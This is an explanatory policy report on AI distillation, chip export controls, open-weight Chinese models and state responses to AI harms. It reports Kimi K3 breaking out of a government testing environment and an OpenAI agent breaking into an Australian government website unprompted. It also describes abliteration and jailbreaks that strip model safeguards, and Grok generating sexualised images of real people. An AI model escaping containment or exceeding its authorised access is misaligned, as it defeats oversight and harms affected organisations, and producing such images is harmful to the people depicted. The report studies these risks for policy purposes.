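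Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that researchers outside Moonshot saw a lack of evidence for the US charge, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. But The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is some evidence for the charge, because it suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. It doesn't show how that text got there, since people widely post Claude's answers on the public internet.

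The June shutdown limited how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5 in particular. Moonshot had ordinary access to Fable 5 for three days in June and about two weeks in July before it presented K3. That was long enough to collect data for the last stage of training, but not to build K3.

Huang spoke of getting as much out of 20 trillion tokens of training data as out of 40 trillion. If Moonshot had distilled ten billion tokens, they would make up 0.05% of 20 trillion. Data from the last stage of training influences a model far more than its share of the total would suggest, so distillation may still have mattered a lot. Moonshot's explanation and the American one could each account for part of K3's abilities.

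China's government rejects the charge. The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral, common technique and accused Washington of "double standards", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese firms. The ministry also complained that American security agencies were intervening in an ordinary commercial matter, according to a summary in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

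The ministry has a point about double standards. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, alleging that it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude. One of their lawsuits covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion.

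The comparison with Chinese models is weaker because a developer that publishes its weights generally invites others to build on them, while Anthropic's terms forbid this use and its customers must identify themselves. The strongest part of the American case is therefore the use of thousands of false accounts. Even so, it is unclear whether distillers committed a crime. According to Just Security, a charge of unauthorised access might fit better than theft of trade secrets, because no court has settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Prosecutors would also struggle to bring anyone in China to trial.

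### Why chips are a chokepoint

A developer that has collected the answers still needs computing power to train a model on them, and most advanced AI chips depend on American technology. This gives the US government leverage over foreign developers that Anthropic's terms of service do not provide. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis which found that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China controls 14%.

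Chinese companies can get around these restrictions by renting computing power abroad, and since 2022 they have increasingly done so from data centres in Southeast Asia. A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia or Singapore without ever taking possession of them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

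US law left this option largely open. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power from chips that it would have needed a licence to buy.

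Chip smuggling is the other gap, and the evidence for it is patchier because it is done in secret. In February 2026 a senior US official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which are advanced Nvidia chips barred from export to China. In July, according to The Indian Express, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used such chips in Thailand. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he had found DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group using Blackwell chips for their latest models.

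These claims come from American officials and one independent researcher, and a company that uses a Blackwell chip may have rented it abroad rather than smuggled it. Still, the claims together make it hard to believe that the export controls have kept the best chips from China's leading developers. The controls seem to have made those chips scarcer and more expensive.

American policy has not been consistent either. In January 2026 the administration stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, to commercial buyers in China, and began deciding case by case.

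### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department restricted overseas renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another restricted country. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese under this rule, although it did not when it bought access to GPT or Gemini.

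"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a training run across them.

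The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator abroad needs authorisation if it later starts using its chips for a restricted customer on this scale. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Many existing rentals can therefore continue for now, and it is too early to judge the rule by its results.

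Commerce relies on suppliers to help enforce the rule. They must check who owns the data centre's customers and keep records. Suppliers do not benefit from failing to ask, because the law presumes that they knew of the forbidden use if a data centre will not provide this information, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule is looser than a ban. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that Commerce will review applications case by case, so it may approve some. The rule exempts computing for recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. It may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale sees it as an apparent expansion of Commerce's authority, and the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, the same bill that casts doubt on the June order on Claude.

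### What depends on Malaysia, Thailand and other hosts

In the same rule, Commerce identifies five countries where it sees an unusually high risk that buyers will divert advanced chips: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Vanguard USA reports that suppliers now need a licence to send such chips there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report on their chips every month.

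American officials can stop a shipment before it leaves, but they cannot inspect a data centre in Johor or Bangkok themselves. To count the machines there, they need the owner's records or the host government's inspectors. A false customer name on a rental contract is also hard to detect from Washington, but local authorities can find out much more about who the real customer is.

Host countries have a reason to help, because Commerce may impose import restrictions on those that tolerate evasion. It may also put companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist of firms that need a licence to obtain American technology. A data centre needs new chips every few years, so an operator that breaks the rule also risks losing its future supply. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Power use is a useful check because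 running many AI chips takes a lot of electricity.

Early signs suggest that data centre operators are adjusting. Headlines and captions in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mention Asian data centres looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand, and a 7% fall in the hourly price of one Nvidia chip between the end of October and late November. Lower Chinese demand could explain the fall in price, but so could a larger supply of chips.

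Host countries' interests do not always match those of the United States. Malaysia gains investment and jobs from data centres whoever rents them. If it enforces the rule strictly and a neighbour does not, some of the business may move to the neighbour (regulatory arbitrage). This is milder than a pure weakest-link problem, because the neighbour also needs chips whose export the United States controls. A lax country can undermine the rule with the chips it already has, but only until they are out of date or the United States stops sending more.

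### Reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The best evidence that these measures work is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, carried by The Business Times. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but this person thought the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

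Moonshot's major releases usually come about six months apart. The company expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters.

This evidence is better than a count of banned accounts because it concerns the effect on developers, but it is still thin. The claim about distillation safeguards comes from one anonymous person, who called them only a partial cause of the delay. Large models often run late for technical reasons, and someone close to a company may prefer to blame American restrictions. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Moonshot's figure is a forecast about a complete loss of access, which the rule does not impose.

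Z.AI also kept releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is right, restrictions on computing power may partly be pushing Chinese developers to use it more efficiently. Z.AI has been under US restrictions since January 2025, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List under its other name, Zhipu.

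A simple calculation shows what longer intervals would mean for everyone else. Suppose that a new ability appears in an American model at a random time, and that a Chinese developer's next release always includes it. If a developer releases a model every T months, and n developers space their releases evenly, the average wait for the next release is

W = T / 2n

| Developers releasing comparable models | Average wait if each releases every 6 months | Average wait if each releases every 12 months |
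|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 6 | 2 weeks | 1 month |

If Moonshot were the only developer that mattered, doubling the time between its releases would add three months on average to the lead time. With six developers, the number named in the advisory, doubling that time for all of them would add about two weeks. Real releases are unevenly spaced and vary in quality, and no developer can copy every ability by its next release, so the true waits are longer. Even so, slowing one developer achieves little when others are about to release something similar, whereas the chip rule could slow all of them together.

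### Slower rivals and less misuse

Delaying a Chinese model does not by itself reduce misuse. If GLM-5.5 is delayed from November to March, American companies keep their commercial lead longer, but a fraudster who was content with the previous model can keep using it.

The delay protects people when the delayed model lacks adequate safeguards and would have given attackers a new ability, and when defenders use the extra time. A hospital, for example, can patch the flaws that a more capable model would have found. If it does not, the same attack comes a few months later. Delaying models and strengthening defences therefore work together, because the delay gives defenders the time they need. Semafor's technology editor treated the two as alternatives, arguing that nobody can stop software at the border and that countries should strengthen their own defences instead.

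Delaying Chinese models matters more directly when the feared user is the Chinese state. Just Security cites dozens of procurement contracts in which China's military sought systems built on DeepSeek models. A military that relies on domestic models is affected by any slowdown in their development, and it has fewer alternatives than a criminal who can use any available model. Chip controls and defences against distillation are therefore roughly the right kind of measures against this misuse. China would not agree to a treaty designed to keep its military behind, so the United States would have to act alone or with its allies.

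The measures could also do some harm. A developer with too few chips may cut its safety testing before it cuts training. Customers who cannot get an American model may turn to a Chinese one with weaker safeguards. China could also retaliate, and Just Security considers restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals China's most consequential option.

Neither measure affects models that people can already download. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up between half a byte and one byte, the model fits in the memory of roughly 20 to 40 H100s. The chip rule applies only from 750 H100s, and only to companies from restricted countries, so a criminal group in Europe could rent enough chips to run the model without being covered.

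## Foreign models that anyone can download

A criminal group that has downloaded Kimi K3 can use it without an account with Moonshot or permission from any government. The danger from its copy depends mostly on what the model can do and how well defenders prepared before its release.

### What changes once the weights are public

Once someone downloads a model, its developer can no longer see how it is used. If the hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign had run a downloaded model on a rented server, only the server's owner could have noticed the misuse. Companies that rent out servers do not normally inspect what their customers do on them.

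The developer also cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Moonshot can fix such behaviour in the version it hosts and in later releases, but anyone with the original weights can keep running them.

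Users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, as a thief can with stolen weights. They can also use a method called abliteration, which involves finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it. The Centre for Future Generations says users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models with minimal effort.

A downloaded model can run in any country that has the hardware. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. New laptops can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. A gang that can rent a server can therefore run the strongest published models well before a lone fraudster with a home computer can.

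### DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Three Chinese models released in 2026 show how close downloadable models have come to the best American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already open-weight in April, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June. SemiAnalysis (2026) lists them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. According to TechInformed, it later released them under a custom licence. Licence terms may restrict honest companies, but they don't technically prevent criminals from using a model.

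| Model | Closest US match in government tests | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber abilities | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3, cyber abilities | Above GLM-5.2, well below the best US models | No estimate in months |

The estimate for DeepSeek comes from CAISI (2026), which treats AI models like students sitting the same exam. The probability p that a model solves a task depends on the model's capability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

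p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits θ and δ to the test results and reports capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The gap varies a lot by task. V4 Pro scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5, but on a set of difficult hacking challenges it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. The free model is therefore nearly as useful as GPT-5.5 to someone who wants scientific answers, but much less useful to a hacker.

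In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some of them private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which may well want to see a large American lead, but choosing the tests in advance left it little room to pick ones that favored American models.

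The fall from eight months to six does not prove that China is catching up, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a somewhat different set of tests and both estimates have margins of error.

Kimi K3 narrowed the cyber gap further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best US models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

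The evaluators also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 looks stronger on general rankings. The Atlantic Council reports that in mid-July the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6.

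### What their safeguards stopped

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. The model refused most of them, even when the evaluators used the best of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. In the biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI checked whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the biology results do not show how much the model would help an attacker.

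GLM-5.2 was far more willing to help when the request was presented as a technical job. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks either. A hacker who leaves out the criminal motive may therefore not need to remove the safeguards.

CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place, so these results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the models. GLM-5.2's better safeguards still stop an impulsive user who types a malicious request into a copy hosted by someone else, but not a group that runs its own copy and edits it.

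### Lead time

While an ability is found only in guarded models, defenders can prepare for attacks that most attackers cannot yet carry out. This lead time ends when a model that anyone can obtain has the same ability.

Suppose that the lead is L months, that defenders take s months to notice the danger and start work, and that the defence takes d months to install. The number of months for which people are exposed is

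E = s + d − L

If the result is zero or less, the defence is ready in time. With a lead of six months and an immediate start, a defence that takes three months is ready three months early, while one that takes twelve months leaves people exposed for six months.

| Lead time | Defence that takes 3 months | Defence that takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Ready 1 month early | 8 months too late |
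| 6 months | Ready 3 months early | 6 months too late |
| 8 months | Ready 5 months early | 4 months too late |

The three leads that CAISI measured suggest that the published models of 2026 left enough time for quick repairs but too little for slow ones, such as replacing old hospital equipment. The lead for the particular ability matters more than the overall figure. For example, a hospital worried about hacking had four months before GLM-5.2 rather than the overall six.

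Defenders can lose their lead by starting late. If a bank has a six-month lead but takes four months to notice the danger and three more to build its defence, it finishes one month late. Members of Project Glasswing could start early with Mythos 5, but an organisation without such access may learn of the danger only from public test results or an attack. The June closure of Mythos 5 therefore took away part of foreign defenders' lead.

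Copying and more efficient training shorten the lead, while chip shortages lengthen it. The chip limits may take longer to show results than the measures against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that developers use distilled answers mainly in the last stage of training, so losing them slows updates first. Losing rented chips does more harm to the long first stage of training a new flagship model. The chip limits also affect developers differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

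A developer can lengthen the lead by hosting a model for a while before publishing its weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August, and planned to wait about two weeks. Ding and Anderson report that the company also carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published. Two weeks is enough to repair some software flaws, and Z.ai didn't need anyone else's agreement to delay publication.

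### What an importing state can still do

Once people can download a foreign model, their government can no longer prevent its publication, but it still has some power over how they use it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

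Hosting is probably the best remaining point of control for existing models. Many people who use open-weight models rent access from a company that runs them instead of downloading them. According to National Law Review, Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many different models. Amazon's cloud service also offers Z.ai's models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise argues that firms providing access are often better placed to act than those that develop the models.

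A state could require hosts on its territory to screen requests, close criminals' accounts and warn victims. That would restore most of the tools Anthropic used against the hackers in 2025. The rule would catch opportunists who want an easy service, but not gangs that run their own servers or rent from a host abroad. Each additional country that adopted the rule would leave fewer careless hosts to rent from.

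Controlling chips gives a state more power over future models than over those already published. When the Commerce Department loosened its policy on selling H200 chips to China in January 2026, it required cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. In an older rule, from January 2025, the department claimed authority over weights trained anywhere on American chips. It stopped enforcing that rule but never removed it, according to National Law Review. The rule covers only closed models, so it would not apply to an open model like K3.

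In July, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would be fairly easy to enforce against a bank or a carmaker, but it would do little to prevent misuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes it because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's opposition is more convincing because it sells a competing product and would gain from the ban. A ban might still make sense for other reasons, such as keeping a model with hidden faults out of a power station.

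A milder option is to keep the models legal and put duties on the companies behind them. Tech Policy Press rejects bans but argues that developers of open models, like everyone else, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. In the United States, a licensing system for weights could also conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech but recommends building free speech protections into such a system anyway.

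Governments can test foreign models cheaply and without anyone's permission. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot presented the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. Publication has sometimes been slower. In Just Security, a former US official describes seeing CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. Fast publication matters because it lets defenders start work sooner (a smaller s in the formula above). The British and American testers could warn people about K3, but only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have stopped its release.

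### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controls that would give Beijing that power. Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model passes any of three thresholds.

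| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None; the largest used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen models |
| A place in the world's top ten | Unclear, since the draft names no official ranking |

The ranking could be for performance, number of users, safety or training efficiency, so the last threshold could apply to almost any successful model. The draft would also ban some exports outright. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, these include AI that is highly successful at writing malicious code, getting past defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself.

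The licence requirement has wide exceptions. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, so the rule would not cover V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or K3. Developers who want to publish a new restricted model would get an "automatic" licence. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for such licences in technology exports, but that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. If licences for technology exports took as long, they would add about two weeks to the lead time.

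The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish sooner. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a very large model can avoid the licence by publishing it before the final rule takes effect, so the draft could shorten the lead for a few months.

The ministry says it wants to keep attack tools away from terrorists and other malicious groups. That motive is plausible for the ban on malicious code, but the list also covers chip designs and solar technology. Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* concludes that Beijing mainly wants leverage, because the order changes almost nothing now but lets Beijing slow or stop exports later. The draft does not restrict foreigners from using Chinese models over the internet, and such use keeps them dependent on a Chinese provider.

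If Chinese companies hosted their models instead of publishing the weights, they could refuse requests and close accounts. This would still help against misuse, whatever Beijing's motive for the change, but the companies would be unlikely to block hackers who work for the Chinese state.

The controls are still unfinished. Public comment closed on 15 November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), written five days later, describes their scope as unsettled. But exporters of the listed technologies must already register with the ministry before each transfer.

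### Whether publication is slowing

China's government had been considering limits for some months. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report from early July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, including by barring public release. Yet on 17 July President Xi Jinping publicly praised open-source AI as a "historic opportunity". After the October draft, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* suggested that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for published models.

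The evidence so far suggests that developers are publishing more cautiously but have not stopped. By mid-November Alibaba had presented a new flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, although in July it had promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these changes to the government's signals. But DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running AI models more efficiently, four days after the draft came out.

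Limiting a model's dangerous abilities may protect people for longer than training it to refuse requests. If Tencent kept hacking material out of Hy4's training data, a criminal would need data, chips and skill to add the ability. If Tencent only trained Hy4 to refuse, the criminal could remove the refusals through abliteration, which edits the model's weights to suppress them. A rule about model weights would be more useful if it distinguished between these two safeguards.

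China could do a lot on its own to limit misuse of downloadable models, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It could not prevent all of it, because companies in France and the United States also publish weights, and some of them would probably gain users if Chinese developers stopped.

### The case for openness

The best-known defence of open-weight models is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July whose signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories accept that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix more faults in a model they can examine. They also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

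Downloadable models also help defenders. A hospital in Brazil can run GLM-5.2 on its own server to look for flaws in its software without sending patient records abroad or waiting for a place in Project Glasswing. An order like the one in June could not cut off the hospital's access.

Amodei agrees that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but he doubts that wide access always favours the defender. In his main example, biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to develop and deliver. In terms of the formula, a lead of four to eight months is too short when the defence takes several years.

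Separating software harms from biological ones resolves part of the disagreement. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find a software flaw, and a repair may take only days, so openness can plausibly help if people install the repairs. In biology, access to the model helps defenders much less, so publishing a model with dangerous abilities is harder to justify.

The other main argument for open weights is independence from foreign suppliers, and it appeals most to countries that build few models. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open weights prevent one government from switching off another country's AI overnight. Many governments have acted on this idea. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that of 40 government-backed model projects outside the United States and China that disclose how they were built, 23 use an existing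 open-weight model for at least some of the work.

CFG warns that Europe would only swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. This is partly right, because a country that builds on Qwen depends on Alibaba for the next version, which Announcement No. 48 could delay or stop. But the country keeps the version it has, since Beijing cannot recall downloaded copies, whether an Indian ministry or a criminal holds them.

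Some proposals try to keep most of these benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends deciding how openly to release each model based on its safety test results. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says it would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they endanger China too.

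### How much risk published models add

Defenders of openness often say that published models add little to existing risks. A fair test compares what an attacker can do with the model to what the same attacker could do with only search engines, ordinary hacking tools and hosted models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the implications of open models are often hard to quantify, so people can stress whichever risks or benefits they already care about.

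The claim holds for much everyday misuse. Fraudsters could write convincing letters before K3 existed. Skilled hackers have other tools, and four closed models that the public can use had already completed the simulated network attack in government tests.

But the free models trail by less in practice than they did in those tests, because the evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers of GPT-5.5 have to get past safeguards that people running K3 don't face. An attacker may therefore find a weaker model that always helps more useful than a stronger one that often refuses.

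K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If it really succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

At the measured success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%. A group with its own copy can keep trying for the price of the computing power, against one company or a hundred, with no provider to close its account. The evaluators' ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well, and it could be under 1% or over 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders or alarms, and the evaluators gave K3 its initial access. The result therefore applies mainly to small, badly protected organisations that someone has already got into.

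In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows that criminals find published models useful, though some of these hackers would probably have attacked with other tools. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2 could solve some tasks that required several steps of exploitation and a change of plan when the first attempt failed.

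The claim is also misleading when people apply it to one release at a time. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack, which someone could call a small addition to what was already available. The next model may add another six. Each release then looks minor compared with the last, even though together they take attackers from a model that stops a third of the way through the attack to one that completes it.

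## What the country where the harm occurs can do: Grok images and the Medicare breach

The country where the harm occurs can put pressure on the company that runs an AI service, even if that company is abroad. There is no such company to pressure when a criminal runs a downloaded model.

In 2026, governments tried to respond to harm from foreign developers' AI in two very different cases. In January they confronted the developer of Grok, an American chatbot that people were using to undress women and children in photographs. In September Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government websites. Nobody had told the agent to do this, so the breach was an accident rather than misuse, but it tested the same powers over a foreign developer.

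### The Grok images and the first responses

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, develops Grok and built it into X, Musk's social network. In December 2025 users discovered that they could have Grok remove the clothes from a photograph of a real person. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* puts the output at thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of them of minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which then spread on X. That figure is an outside estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, not a count from X's records.

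Many governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. French investigators raided X's offices in Paris, Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

The blocks did not need xAI's cooperation, because a government can order local internet providers to stop connecting people to a service. Someone in Jakarta could still reach Grok through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, though many casual users probably did not bother. The bigger gap is that Indonesia's block hinders only users in Indonesia, so it does not protect a woman in Jakarta from being digitally undressed by a user in Texas. The block also takes Grok away from Indonesians who use it for harmless tasks such as homework.

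Britain and the European Union opened investigations instead. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began one in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). By October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. If it thinks X did, it must publish a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision.

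The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. Vergnolle writes that the Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December and that Grok was missing from the risk reports X must file under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

### What X changed, and for whom

On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Five days later it said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user. It also blocked people from generating such images in places where the images are illegal. The editing restriction was therefore worldwide, while the block on generating images depended on the user's location.

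Just Security treats the location-based block as proof that xAI would do only the minimum, country by country. That is a little harsh, since another restriction applied to all users, but the announced restrictions did not always work. Reuters found that Grok continued to produce sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

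A block based on the user's location has the same gap as Indonesia's block. British law ought to matter most when the woman pictured lives in Leeds, but the software checks the location of the person making the picture. If that place has no law against such pictures, the block doesn't apply.

Later changes were more clearly limited to one country. By October SpaceXAI had stopped users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornography with its separate Grok chatbot. Ofcom also found during its investigation that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X changed its service in response. An investigation can evidently bring results long before any fine, but British pressure mainly protected people in Britain.

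### How a state reaches a foreign company

To pressure a foreign company, a regulator needs something in its own territory to act on, such as the company's money or customers, or another firm the company relies on.

| Lever | Effect on a large company such as X | Effect on a small anonymous app |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | The state can collect from local offices, bank accounts and advertisers | There may be nobody to bill |
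| Loss of market access | The company loses customers and advertising income | The app can return under another name |
| Orders to app stores, search engines and payment firms | The company loses new users and some of its income | The app may lose most of its customers until it finds another route |
| Network blocking | Most local users lose access | A new web address gets round the block |

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But it has fined only two companies, X (€120 million in December 2025) and the shopping site Temu (€200 million in May 2026), according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. The fine on X came before the investigation into Grok. Proceedings are also slow. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and, more than two years later, had only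 preliminary findings on scam advertisements.

App stores and payment firms are chokepoints because thousands of services depend on a few of them. Apple and Google have offices and income in nearly every rich country, so a government that cannot find an app's owner can still order the two companies to remove it. In January some US senators asked both companies to remove X itself from their stores. Removal would have stopped new downloads, but X's website, and probably the copies already on people's phones, would have kept working.

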